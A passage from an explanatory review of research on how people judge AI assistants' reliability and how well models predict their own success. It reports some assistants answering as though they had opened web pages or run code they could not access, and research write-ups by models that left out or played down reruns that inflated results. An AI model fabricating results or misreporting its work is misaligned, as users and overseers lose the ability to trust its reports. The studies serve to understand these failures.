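In the main experiment, 449 online workers labeled 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels for each. They earned five cents for every correct answer. Some worked alone, while others could hand any photograph to an image-recognition program and earn the five cents if it was right. The researchers told them how accurate the program was overall.

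The program got 77% of the photographs right by itself, and people working alone averaged 71.7%. People who could delegate photographs to the program averaged 74.0%, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. They would have done better by delegating every photograph.

Fügener and colleagues then reversed the roles. Another group had labeled every photograph alone, and the researchers used a person's answer whenever the program's confidence score fell below people's average accuracy. This raised average accuracy to 87.0%. Only three of the 146 people lowered accuracy below the program's own, so even people who were fairly bad at the task were useful.

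People and the program therefore had complementary skills. If every photograph had gone to whichever of the two would get it right, average accuracy would have been 89.9%, which means a typical person knew the answer to about 13 of the 23 photographs the program got wrong. People had difficulty recognizing which photographs to keep for themselves.

In a second experiment, 453 people also rated their certainty in each answer from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to delegate any photograph they were less than fully certain about, and delegated such photographs automatically for another group.

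| | Share delegated | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People readily followed the advice, so Fügener and colleagues conclude that they weren't particularly averse to using the program. But delegating more than twice as often only raised people's performance to the program's level. People's certainty fell as the photographs got harder, except on the 41 photographs that fewer than 70% of people could label correctly, where certainty had no clear relationship with difficulty. Fügener and colleagues attribute the poor delegation to a lack of "metaknowledge", their term for knowing what one knows, which is one part of metacognition.

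People still had some idea of what they knew. In the group without advice, they were right 87% of the time when they were most certain and 43% when they were least certain, which is quite good discrimination. They had trouble telling hard photographs from very hard ones, but that analysis used averages for each photograph, so it could have missed someone who knew terriers well.

Feedback, which should help if users learn from experience, made almost no difference in a further experiment with almost 300 people. After every photograph, the researchers showed half of them the correct answer next to their own answer and the program's, which is clearer evidence than most users of an assistant get. The people who got this feedback delegated 12.4% of the photographs, and the others delegated 12.0%. Accuracy was 54.4% with feedback and 53.4% without. Both groups did much worse than the people in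 the earlier experiments, which Fügener and colleagues connect with a general decline in online workers' performance during the pandemic. Some of them may not have been paying much attention, so the result is weaker evidence about people who care whether they get the right answer. Still, it is discouraging that people who were right barely half the time saw a better program's answers for 100 rounds and kept nearly nine in ten photographs for themselves.

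The differences between an image classifier and an assistant could matter. Participants decided whether to delegate without seeing the program's answer, whereas the baker can read the assistant's answer and ask for an explanation. Doing so may help her notice a mistake, or it may persuade her that there isn't one.

The rule for delegating is also less safe for the baker. In the experiment, a person who didn't know the label lost nothing by handing the photograph over, however bad the program was. If the baker follows the same rule and leaves the tax threshold to the assistant because she doesn't know it, a wrong figure could cost her a fine, and she could look the threshold up instead. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, treat delegation as requiring people to assess both their own capabilities and the AI's. The baker knows she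 can't answer the tax question herself, but she also needs to know how often the assistant gets local tax rules right, and she can't learn that by examining her own knowledge.

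## The view that people misjudge AI because they expect it to fail where people fail

A second view is that people misjudge an AI assistant because they assess its skills as they would a person's. If an assistant explains a complicated clause in a baker's lease, the baker may also trust it to count the days until the lease runs out, because a person who could explain the clause could also do the count. More experience won't necessarily help her, since she may draw the wrong conclusion from each thing she sees it do.

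### Why a better model can do worse

Developers usually test a large language model, the kind of program behind today's assistants, on a fixed set of questions, but users choose their own, partly based on what they think the model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) work out the consequences of this difference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*

They write b(x | f) for a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that model f will answer question x correctly. After she sees how the model answers a different question, x′, her belief becomes b(x | x′, f). The *human generalization function* is the rule that takes people from what they have seen to this new belief. In the simplest case, she uses the model on every question where her belief is above some threshold. That threshold might be 50% for someone looking for gift ideas and 99% for a nurse checking a dose.

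Users are affected by a model's accuracy on the questions they give it, which can be quite different from its accuracy on a fixed test. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question. But a user who tries both may correctly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic and wrongly conclude that the second is good at all of mathematics. If she has equal numbers of the three kinds of question and gives each model only those she thinks it can answer, she will get no wrong answers from the first model, but a third of the second model's answers will be wrong.

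She will also get twice as many right answers from the second model. Vafa and colleagues measure average accuracy on the questions people choose, which doesn't account for how many questions a model handles. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful to her. The second is worse only if a wrong answer does more harm than that.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that if one model is at least as good as another on every question, it can still score lower, depending on which questions each model is given. This is possible whenever the better model makes some mistakes and the worse one gets something right, because the better model could be given only a question it gets wrong and the worse model only a question it gets right. Nobody would choose questions like that on purpose, so they needed evidence of how people do choose.

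### What people infer from a single answer

In an online survey, each respondent considered 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw the model's response to the other question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from two standard test collections and covered 79 tasks, from college medicine to logic puzzles. The survey produced 18,972 of these judgments.

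Most randomly chosen pairs changed nobody's beliefs, which is reasonable, since a correct answer about a television sitcom is hardly evidence about arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used mostly those pairs in later rounds. People's inferences had enough structure for BERT to learn. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, it picked out the one that did 81% of the time, compared with 60% for predictions based only on whether the AI had answered correctly and 50% for chance.

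People seem to judge AI much as they judge each other. BERT predicted a change of belief more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). If a model answers a basic question about color correctly, people are unlikely to change their minds about whether it can answer a difficult chemistry question, but they are more likely to if it gets the color question wrong. One respondent explained a judgment by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question."

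Expecting an AI to fail where people fail works badly when the model makes different mistakes than people do. Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly tracked the players on a soccer team as they swapped positions. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve another puzzle with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test of whether the same habits work better for judging people than for judging AI. Respondents saw answers to chemistry questions and logic puzzles and knew that each came from either a person or an AI system, but not which. Their confidence matched later performance more closely when the answers came from people. Respondents didn't know the source, so their attitudes to AI can't explain the difference. This is the study's most direct evidence for the view that people's rules of inference fit people and not AI,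 but the test covered only two kinds of question, and the human answers came from 15 people.

### First at 50% and last at 99%

The best-known result of the study concerns eight models, which Vafa and colleagues ranked by how well people's beliefs matched their performance. For each pair of questions, they used the score

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where b is the person's belief and y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and α sets how much more the wrong ones count. An α of 1 corresponds to a person with a 50% threshold, and an α of 99 to one with a 99% threshold. The researchers then divided by the highest possible total, so that the scores run from 0 to 1. These are the results for four of the models:

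| | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (largest version) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (a small model) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 came first of the eight at 50% and last at 99%, and Alpaca did the opposite. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. This could happen because a better model gets the first question right more often, which makes people more confident about the next one, even when the model is about to get it wrong.

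However, the gap between the first and last models is 0.103 at a 50% threshold and only 0.013 at 99%. With an α of 99, nearly all of the score comes from the questions a model got wrong, so a score of about 0.38 means that people gave those wrong answers roughly a 60% chance of being right, as they did for all eight models. This supports the claim that people were no better at doubting GPT-4's mistakes than Alpaca's more than it supports the claim that they were worse. The score also doesn't depend on whether people's estimates meet the threshold. A nurse who insists on 99% wouldn't use a model on questions where she gives it a 60% chance, so GPT-4's last place doesn't show that cautious users would accept more of its mistakes.

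This ranking also uses BERT to estimate what people would believe, for 500 sampled pairs of questions, after seeing one answer from a model they had never used. GPT-4 still ranked first at 95% and last at 99% when the researchers used another scoring method. All eight models date from 2023, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. Real users also see hundreds of answers, and Rambachan suggests in MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) that people may get better at such predictions just by using the models more.

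### A very good mathematician

Vafa and colleagues show that people generalize in a regular way, but they don't say much about what the rule is. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose a two-part rule that they call human projection.

The first is the "ability model", a theory of how people judge one another. In this model, a person's chance of succeeding at a task rises with their ability in the subject and falls with the task's difficulty. Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong pupils solve 96% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 80% and 20%.

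| The pupil | Chance that the pupil is strong |
|---|---|
| solves a hard problem | 75% |
| solves an easy problem | 55% |
| fails a hard problem | 33% |
| fails an easy problem | 17% |

Success on a hard task and failure on an easy one are the most informative results. This reasoning is sound, and examiners use models based on it to score standardized tests. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had already used such a model to describe people's beliefs about an AI system.

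The second part is where mistakes come in. When people judge AI, they can see how hard a task is for a person but not how hard it is for the AI, so their sense of its difficulty is a blend:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for AI.

If λ is 0, people don't project human difficulty onto the AI at all, and if it is 1, they judge how hard a task is for the AI entirely by how hard it is for humans.

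To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux gave adults online 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. They also gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so how hard people found a problem didn't help predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

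People expected ChatGPT to do worse on harder problems. In the main experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's performance and 222 others predicted that of a randomly chosen person. On average, the first group gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. The second group gave a person about 85% and 30%. The average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to its real accuracy. Like Marta, the people judging ChatGPT had the overall level about right, but unlike her, they expected its accuracy to differ between tasks when it didn't.

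People's expectations of ChatGPT fell about half as steeply with difficulty as their expectations of a person. But Dreyfuss and Raux found that the two slopes were nearly the same among the people who thought most highly of the human test-taker. People seem to have pictured ChatGPT as a very good mathematician rather than as something with its own pattern of strengths, so the shallower slope may not mean that they were only partly projecting human patterns onto it.

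People also learned from ChatGPT's results as the ability model predicts. About 800 people saw ChatGPT succeed or fail at one problem and then revised a prediction about another. Their confidence rose more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one, and fell more after it failed at an easy problem than after it failed at a hard one. The effect of difficulty was about twice as large for successes as for failures.

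For someone who knows nothing about how an AI system works, it is a reasonable first guess that it will struggle with the tasks people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that this projection can arise from limited information rather than simple bias. They also say that their ChatGPT results aren't a general claim about AI. If an assistant does struggle with the same tasks as people, projection will make its user's mental map more accurate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) is one of several formal accounts of uneven competence that address how often this happens. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that even researchers who use language models to simulate survey participants may expect the models to generalize as people do.

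### Sixty decisions with Morgan

Dreyfuss and Raux also asked what happens when people see many problems or answers instead of just one. They first used a mathematical model of a manager who projects completely and has easy and hard tasks to give to either people or AI. If she tries AI on the hard tasks and it beats people, she infers that it has more ability than they do and expects it to be better at the easy tasks too. If it does worse than people, she stops using it for both. She therefore ends up using AI for everything or for nothing, even when it would be best to use it for only one kind of task. Using it for nothing is always stable, because she then sees no results that could change her mind, just as Nadia never saw Tom get a spreadsheet right.

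In the experiment, participants decided 60 times whether a person or an AI system should solve a mathematics problem, and saw after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the "blue" problems and 23% of the "green" ones. The AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each color.

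Half of the participants worked with an AI called "Morgan" that had a humanlike logo. The others used the same AI under the label "black box", with every human reference removed. Dreyfuss and Raux expected removing these references to reduce projection.

| | Morgan (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the best division of work | 55% | 73% |
| Gave everything to the AI | 34% | 15% |

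A humanlike presentation seems to have made people worse at learning where the AI was useful. But a majority found the best division even with Morgan, whereas people who projected completely would have shown all-or-nothing behavior.

The lesson was also hard to learn from the evidence, for reasons unrelated to projection. Someone who split the 30 blue problems evenly between the AI and people would have had 15 results from each to compare, and the true difference was only 12 percentage points. By chance, the AI would look at least as good as people about three times in ten. The mistake also had little effect on the number of problems solved. Giving all of the final 20 problems to the AI would solve 13.2 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best division.

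The table comes from a second, smaller sample. In the first, with 309 people, the black box also reduced the share who gave everything to the AI, but it didn't increase the share who chose the best division. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants hadn't realized which color was harder for people, so in the second sample they labeled the problems "grade school" and "high school". That is plausible, but the improvement from 55% to 73% is based on 117 people and only just reaches statistical significance. The colors also sorted the problems into two kinds for participants, whereas the baker would have to notice for herself that questions about local tax rules belong together.

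People also carry their impressions of an AI between different kinds of tasks, as well as between easier and harder ones. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, with a different accuracy for each task. For every 10 points more accurate people believed the AI was at the end of one task, they believed it was 3 or 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would start afresh each time, which seems too strict, since a system that is good at one task may be a bit more likely to be good at another. Still, the result suggests that people keep something like a single ability score for the whole assistant.

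### Mistakes no person would make

People can project more than difficulty onto AI. Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches a parent's question to one of many answers that staff have already checked, so when it goes wrong, it gives a good answer to a different question.

Some of these mix-ups look more sensible than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain whether the seat should go in the front or the back, or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless to her, but she can imagine a person making the first mistake.

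The researchers found pairs of real conversations like this, in which parents had rated the two answers as equally useless but one as a much more reasonable misunderstanding. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three conversations in which Dewey was helpful, followed by two in which it failed. One group saw reasonable failures and the other saw unreasonable ones. Beliefs about Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more in the second group, and trust fell 75% more. When offered a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to a list of parenting articles, 49% of the first group chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the second. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used the chatbot.

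Here projection led to underreliance. Parents turned away from a chatbot that was usually right because its mistakes looked stupid. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a strange mistake isn't a sign of low quality in a system like Dewey, because it judges similarity differently from a person. They are probably right about Dewey, but it was the only chatbot the participants judged. Chatbots that make stranger mistakes could still make more mistakes, so a parent choosing between two unfamiliar chatbots might reasonably prefer the one whose mistakes she can understand.

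### When easy mistakes did no extra damage

If people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks people do, its mistakes on easy tasks should reduce their reliance on it more than its mistakes on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* and did not find this difference.

Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger ones with forks or loops. The researchers made it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on further diagrams, for a prize of $0.50 per success. The rules made it best to bid what they thought using the tool was worth, so someone who expected a 60% chance of success should have bid $0.30.

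More errors led to lower bids: $0.27 after one, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The kind of error made little difference. People who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid $0.25, a gap that could be due to chance.

This may not contradict Dreyfuss and Raux. Everyone in the experiment saw the same ten tasks, so a tool that failed on the simple diagrams had succeeded on the complex ones. In the example of the teacher and her new pupil, the chance that the pupil is strong falls to 37.5% whether the pupil solves only the easy problem or only the hard one. In the simplest standard version of the ability model, only the number of problems solved matters when everyone attempts the same ones. So people who project completely could still make the same bids in both groups. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw a single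 success or failure, with nothing to offset it.

The bids were also a rather insensitive measure. A participant who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate she had just seen would have bid $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five, a drop of 20 cents. Real bids fell by only 6 cents, perhaps because success also depended on participants' own instructions to the tool. Since the number of errors barely changed the bids, a smaller effect from the type of error could easily have gone undetected. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, people who had seen easy errors did become slightly more negative than the others.

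Anthis and colleagues offer another explanation, which distinguishes *alignment*, meaning whether a tool's pattern of success is what the user expected, from *clarity*, meaning how sure the user is of that pattern. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people rely on it because they know exactly what it does. In the experiment, the errors were all at one end of a list ordered by difficulty, so the pattern was easy to spot. Someone who spotted it could have bid low on simple diagrams and high on complex ones, and the difference would not show in the average.

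People's expectations of AI may also have changed since 2023. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five errors on easy tasks bid less than those who had seen five errors on hard tasks. Participants who followed AI more closely showed no such difference, perhaps because they had already heard that AI can fail at simple things. The researchers found this pattern only while exploring their data, so it needs a separate test.

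The ability model's explanation needs the fewest assumptions and would be easy to test. Researchers could show one group only failures on easy tasks and another only failures on hard tasks, with no successes for either group. Nobody seems to have done this, or to have repeated either Vafa and colleagues' survey or Dreyfuss and Raux's predictions with a current model. Among 2026 studies, Anthis and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a replication, but the errors in it were staged.

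### Expecting an assistant to work like other software

People don't always think of AI as a kind of person. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* describes an experiment with 1,237 people, who predicted that AI would make them significantly faster at simple tasks when it didn't. They didn't make this mistake when they imagined getting help from another participant. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) also found that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. People may be misled here by comparing AI to other machines, which are usually fast.

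Some of Vafa and colleagues' respondents also reasoned this way. One wrote, "This question is just math, it should know," which would be a sound inference about a calculator. Another thought the model had a database of questions it had already answered. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants may have mixed the two comparisons, since they expected a machine to be better at mathematics than people but to struggle with the same problems people do.

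Programmers' conversations with assistants contain clearer examples. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched 11,429 conversations about Python from a free chat service that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The service could only read and write text, with no access to the web, no way to run code and no memory of earlier conversations. In 450 of the conversations, about 4%, users made requests that assumed it could do such things, for example by pasting in a web address and telling the assistant to get data from the page.

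Ordinary software usually makes a missing feature obvious, because there is no button for it or the program shows an error message. The assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of these conversations. In others, it answered as though it had done what the user asked. Among the most common misconceptions, the assistant refused least often where a fake result was easiest to produce. A user who asks for a summary of a web page and receives a plausible one has no reason to suspect that the assistant never opened the page, and will probably make similar requests again.

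O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 450 users may only have been testing what the assistant could do. Many assistants can now search the web and run code, so some of these requests would no longer be mistakes. But these features also make an accurate map harder to keep, because a belief can be right about one product and wrong about another. For example, when OpenAI first let GPT-4 run code in 2023, only paying subscribers who had switched the feature on could use it.

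A subtler mistake is to expect an assistant to follow fixed rules. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study outside programming in which users of an assistant that looked up information commonly expected it to work like a decision tree or a database. One success is strong evidence that such a program will succeed on similar tasks. A currency converter that handles $100 correctly will also handle $250 correctly, and it will give the same result tomorrow.

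An assistant can give different answers to the same question. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that a language model produces a set of probabilities for what comes next, and the product built around it picks from these to write an answer. If the baker asks for the tax threshold and gets the right figure, the assistant might still have given her a different one.

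Lin also notes that users confuse generating an answer with searching for one. The difference matters when the baker decides whether to check the answer. If she believes the assistant looked up the threshold on the tax office's website, she will think the main risk is an out-of-date page. But if it produced the figure from patterns in its training data, the figure may never have been on any page. Some assistants do search before they answer, so she needs to know which happened this time. A list of sources she can open is better evidence of a search than a confident tone.

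## The view that the assistant or its surroundings should tell users where it is reliable

An accountant asked about patent law will usually say it is outside her field, so her client doesn't have to work out her limits from her mistakes. Some researchers want AI assistants to do the same. Users seem to be poor at inferring an assistant's limits, and almost nobody has time to test one on every kind of task.

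Earlier results give this view some support. In a simulation by Pearsall and colleagues, teams did worse when members misstated their own expertise. In a study by Fügener and colleagues, an image classifier was better than people at deciding which photographs it should classify and which people should.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues write in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) that an ideal system would recognize its limits and ask for help with problems beyond them. An assistant could pass a hard question to a stronger model, or suggest that the baker call the tax office. Users could also learn where the assistant is reliable from its surroundings, such as a developer's published tests, an employer's rules or a course on known error patterns.

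An assistant's reports about its own reliability will help only if its estimates match its actual performance and users give the reports the right amount of weight, neither of which is guaranteed.

### One answer, one question and one kind of task

If an assistant says it is 70% confident, it isn't obvious what the number describes. Suppose the baker has three questions about tax, and the assistant would get the registration threshold right 90% of the time, the filing deadline 70% of the time and the rate for hot takeaway food 20% of the time. She asks about the deadline and gets an answer.

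Her reliability map should put the assistant at 60% for tax questions, the average of the three. The assistant has a 70% chance of answering the deadline question correctly. The answer on her screen is either right or wrong, so a perfect judge would give it a 100% or 0% chance of being right.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of calibration. *Response calibration* compares a model's confidence with whether one particular answer is right. *Capability calibration* compares it with the share of right answers the model would give if asked the same question many times. The two differ because a model can answer the same question differently each time. For questions that a model had just got wrong, its chance of getting them right on another try ranged from 0 to 100%.

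The distinction changes how to grade an estimate. A common grade is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the assistant puts its chance on the deadline question at 70%, and it does answer that question correctly 70% of the time. It scores 0.09 when the answer is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, or 0.21 on average. Because the estimate is exactly right, the whole 0.21 comes from chance in which answer the assistant produces, and capability calibration subtracts it.

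The chance that the model will answer a question correctly helps the baker decide whether to ask it. Once she has an answer, she needs the chance that this answer is correct. Neither number is enough for her mental map, which requires an average over many questions of the same kind. A developer could estimate that average from the model's own predictions for a few hundred tax questions, but the estimate will be too high if the model is overconfident.

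### How well models predict their own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks without first trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most tended to give higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve. Newer and larger models weren't generally better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

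In a second experiment, overconfidence could cost a model money. Each model received nine job offers in a row, and each job was a programming task that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. A model that took every job would break even on average, and one with perfect knowledge of its limits would average 50 cents per offer. The results of earlier jobs stayed in the conversation, so the models could learn from them.

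Claude 3.5 Sonnet came to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but it was no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Every model kept predicting success more than half the time. The models' choices were close to rational given those estimates, which suggests that they lost money because they overestimated themselves, not because they reasoned badly about risk.

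People are often overconfident too, so an assistant doesn't need perfect self-knowledge to match a human adviser. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked 502 Americans and two chatbots to predict the results of professional football games in the 2023 season. ChatGPT's estimate of its own accuracy was 67.1%, and its actual accuracy was 66.4%. The average person's estimate of their own accuracy was off by about 16 points, compared with 9 for ChatGPT. This is a respectable result for a 2023 chatbot, but it covers only nine weeks of games, and football results are well known to be uncertain.

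*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports larger gaps between models' predicted and actual success on harder work. It tested models on tasks that programmers do by typing commands, such as configuring a server. GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and a small model both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), while the small model failed all 32.

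*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test so far, which used research mathematics. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers dropped 13, mostly because they had already been solved or had no clear true-or-false answer. The model gave itself an average chance of 62% on the remaining 87 and settled 9 of them, or 10%.

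| Stated chance | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

Settling nine open conjectures is a remarkable result, but the model forecast its chances poorly. Its estimates had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by putting 50% on every conjecture. Part of the error probably comes from how it chose the problems. It was more likely to pick conjectures whose difficulty it had underestimated than ones it had overestimated, so its estimates for the chosen problems would tend to be too high even if its estimates for all the candidates were right on average.

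The estimates were much better at ranking the conjectures than at giving the probability of success, with a discrimination of about 71%, against 50% for chance. The 17 conjectures with estimates of 75% or more included four of the nine successes, though their estimates implied about 13. A mathematician who had time to try only 17 conjectures would still have done well to start with these.

### Telling hard tasks from bad attempts

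Models may be better at identifying hard tasks than at detecting when a particular attempt is going badly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small models in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Early in a run, the models' confidence separated tasks that tended to succeed from tasks that tended to fail with a discrimination of about 83%. Between successful and failed attempts at the same task, discrimination was 61% for one model and 46% for the other, fairly close to chance.

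This fits a suggestion that Cash and colleagues take from psychology. People judge their own knowledge partly from the question and partly from how it feels to answer it, such as whether they struggle to remember a name. A chatbot can learn from its training data which questions tend to be hard, but it presumably has no such feeling. The baker's assistant could therefore be fairly good at warning that tax is a risky subject but poor at flagging a tax answer it has just got wrong.

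Asking a model about something other than its confidence may help. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate their answers on several scales. Ratings of how much effort a task had taken, or of the model's ability to do it, often predicted failure better than ratings of confidence. Using the best scale for each model improved discrimination between successes and failures by about 7 to 10 points on average. This slightly overstates the gain, because one of seven scales will usually beat confidence after the fact. Effort ratings predicted failure best on tasks that needed reasoning, while ability and confidence ratings did so on tasks that mostly needed recall.

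Training helps more clearly. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues trained small open models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or hand it to a stronger system. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model for choosing correctly, usually improved its choices without making it worse at solving problems. On mathematics, one model trained this way chose correctly 87.8% of the time. Another version, trained to imitate a stronger model's explanations, kept 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8%, but these were not always the same problems. It chose correctly only 79.0% of the time, compared with the 81.8% it would have reached by keeping every problem.

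However, the standard for being able to solve a mathematics problem was generous, since a model had to get it right only at least once in five attempts. A problem that the model solves 20% of the time would meet that standard about two-thirds of the time, but a user who asks once would usually get a wrong answer.

### Reports on finished work

In Barkan and colleagues' third experiment, models repaired real software and updated their estimates of their chances of success after every step. Most were no better at telling successes from failures by the end, and Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

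Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found the same problem in reviews of finished work. Three models each attempted 100 difficult software repairs. A second copy of the same model then inspected each repair and estimated the chance it was correct.

| | Repairs that worked | Average estimate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
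| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

Copies that saw only the task, before anyone had attempted it, were slightly better at telling which attempts would succeed and which would fail, scoring 62%, 53% and 64%. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they go in the same direction for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair distracts the reviewing copy from how hard the problem was. When they told the reviewing copy to look for bugs, its estimates fell. For Gemini and Claude, they fell more for failed repairs, though this could also be due to chance.

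A written report on finished work can mislead even when all its numbers are correct. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each got 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a new way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

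The models' write-ups would have given readers a different impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance. Both acknowledged in their working notes that this would inflate their scores, but Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the methods at length and barely mentioned the existing work they drew on. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but researchers had to check every result.

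This failure differs from overconfidence because lowering a stated probability can't restore a fact that the model left out. This was a single, unusually open-ended research task, so it doesn't show how often assistants leave out such facts in everyday work. But it is the kind of work where users would most like to rely on the summary.

### From the model's confidence to the reader's

Even when a model has a good signal of its own accuracy, the reader may never receive it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with people's confidence in them. They measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to possible next words. To measure people's confidence, they showed them the answer with the model's ordinary explanation and asked how likely the answer was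 to be correct.

The study had 301 participants and used three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o). The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about 75 to 78% of the time, compared with 59 or 60% for readers. Readers also greatly overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right. "There's a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know," Steyvers says in a UC Irvine announcement (2025).

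In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded, using opening phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some gave no reasons at all. People trusted the confident versions more, and they trusted long explanations more than short ones. But the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% at this with long explanations and 57% with none.

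The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging because it means a few words can convey some of the model's confidence. But nobody in the study used an assistant whose wording followed its confidence. Each question appeared about equally often with each phrase, so "I am sure" was no evidence that the answer was right, but people still believed it.

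Better judgments of the model didn't lead to better answers either. Participants gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's, and these were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they had little else to go on when they learned that an answer was doubtful. A warning helps most when the user has another way to find the answer, as the baker does when "I am not sure" sends her to the tax office's website.

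### A weak model in the classroom

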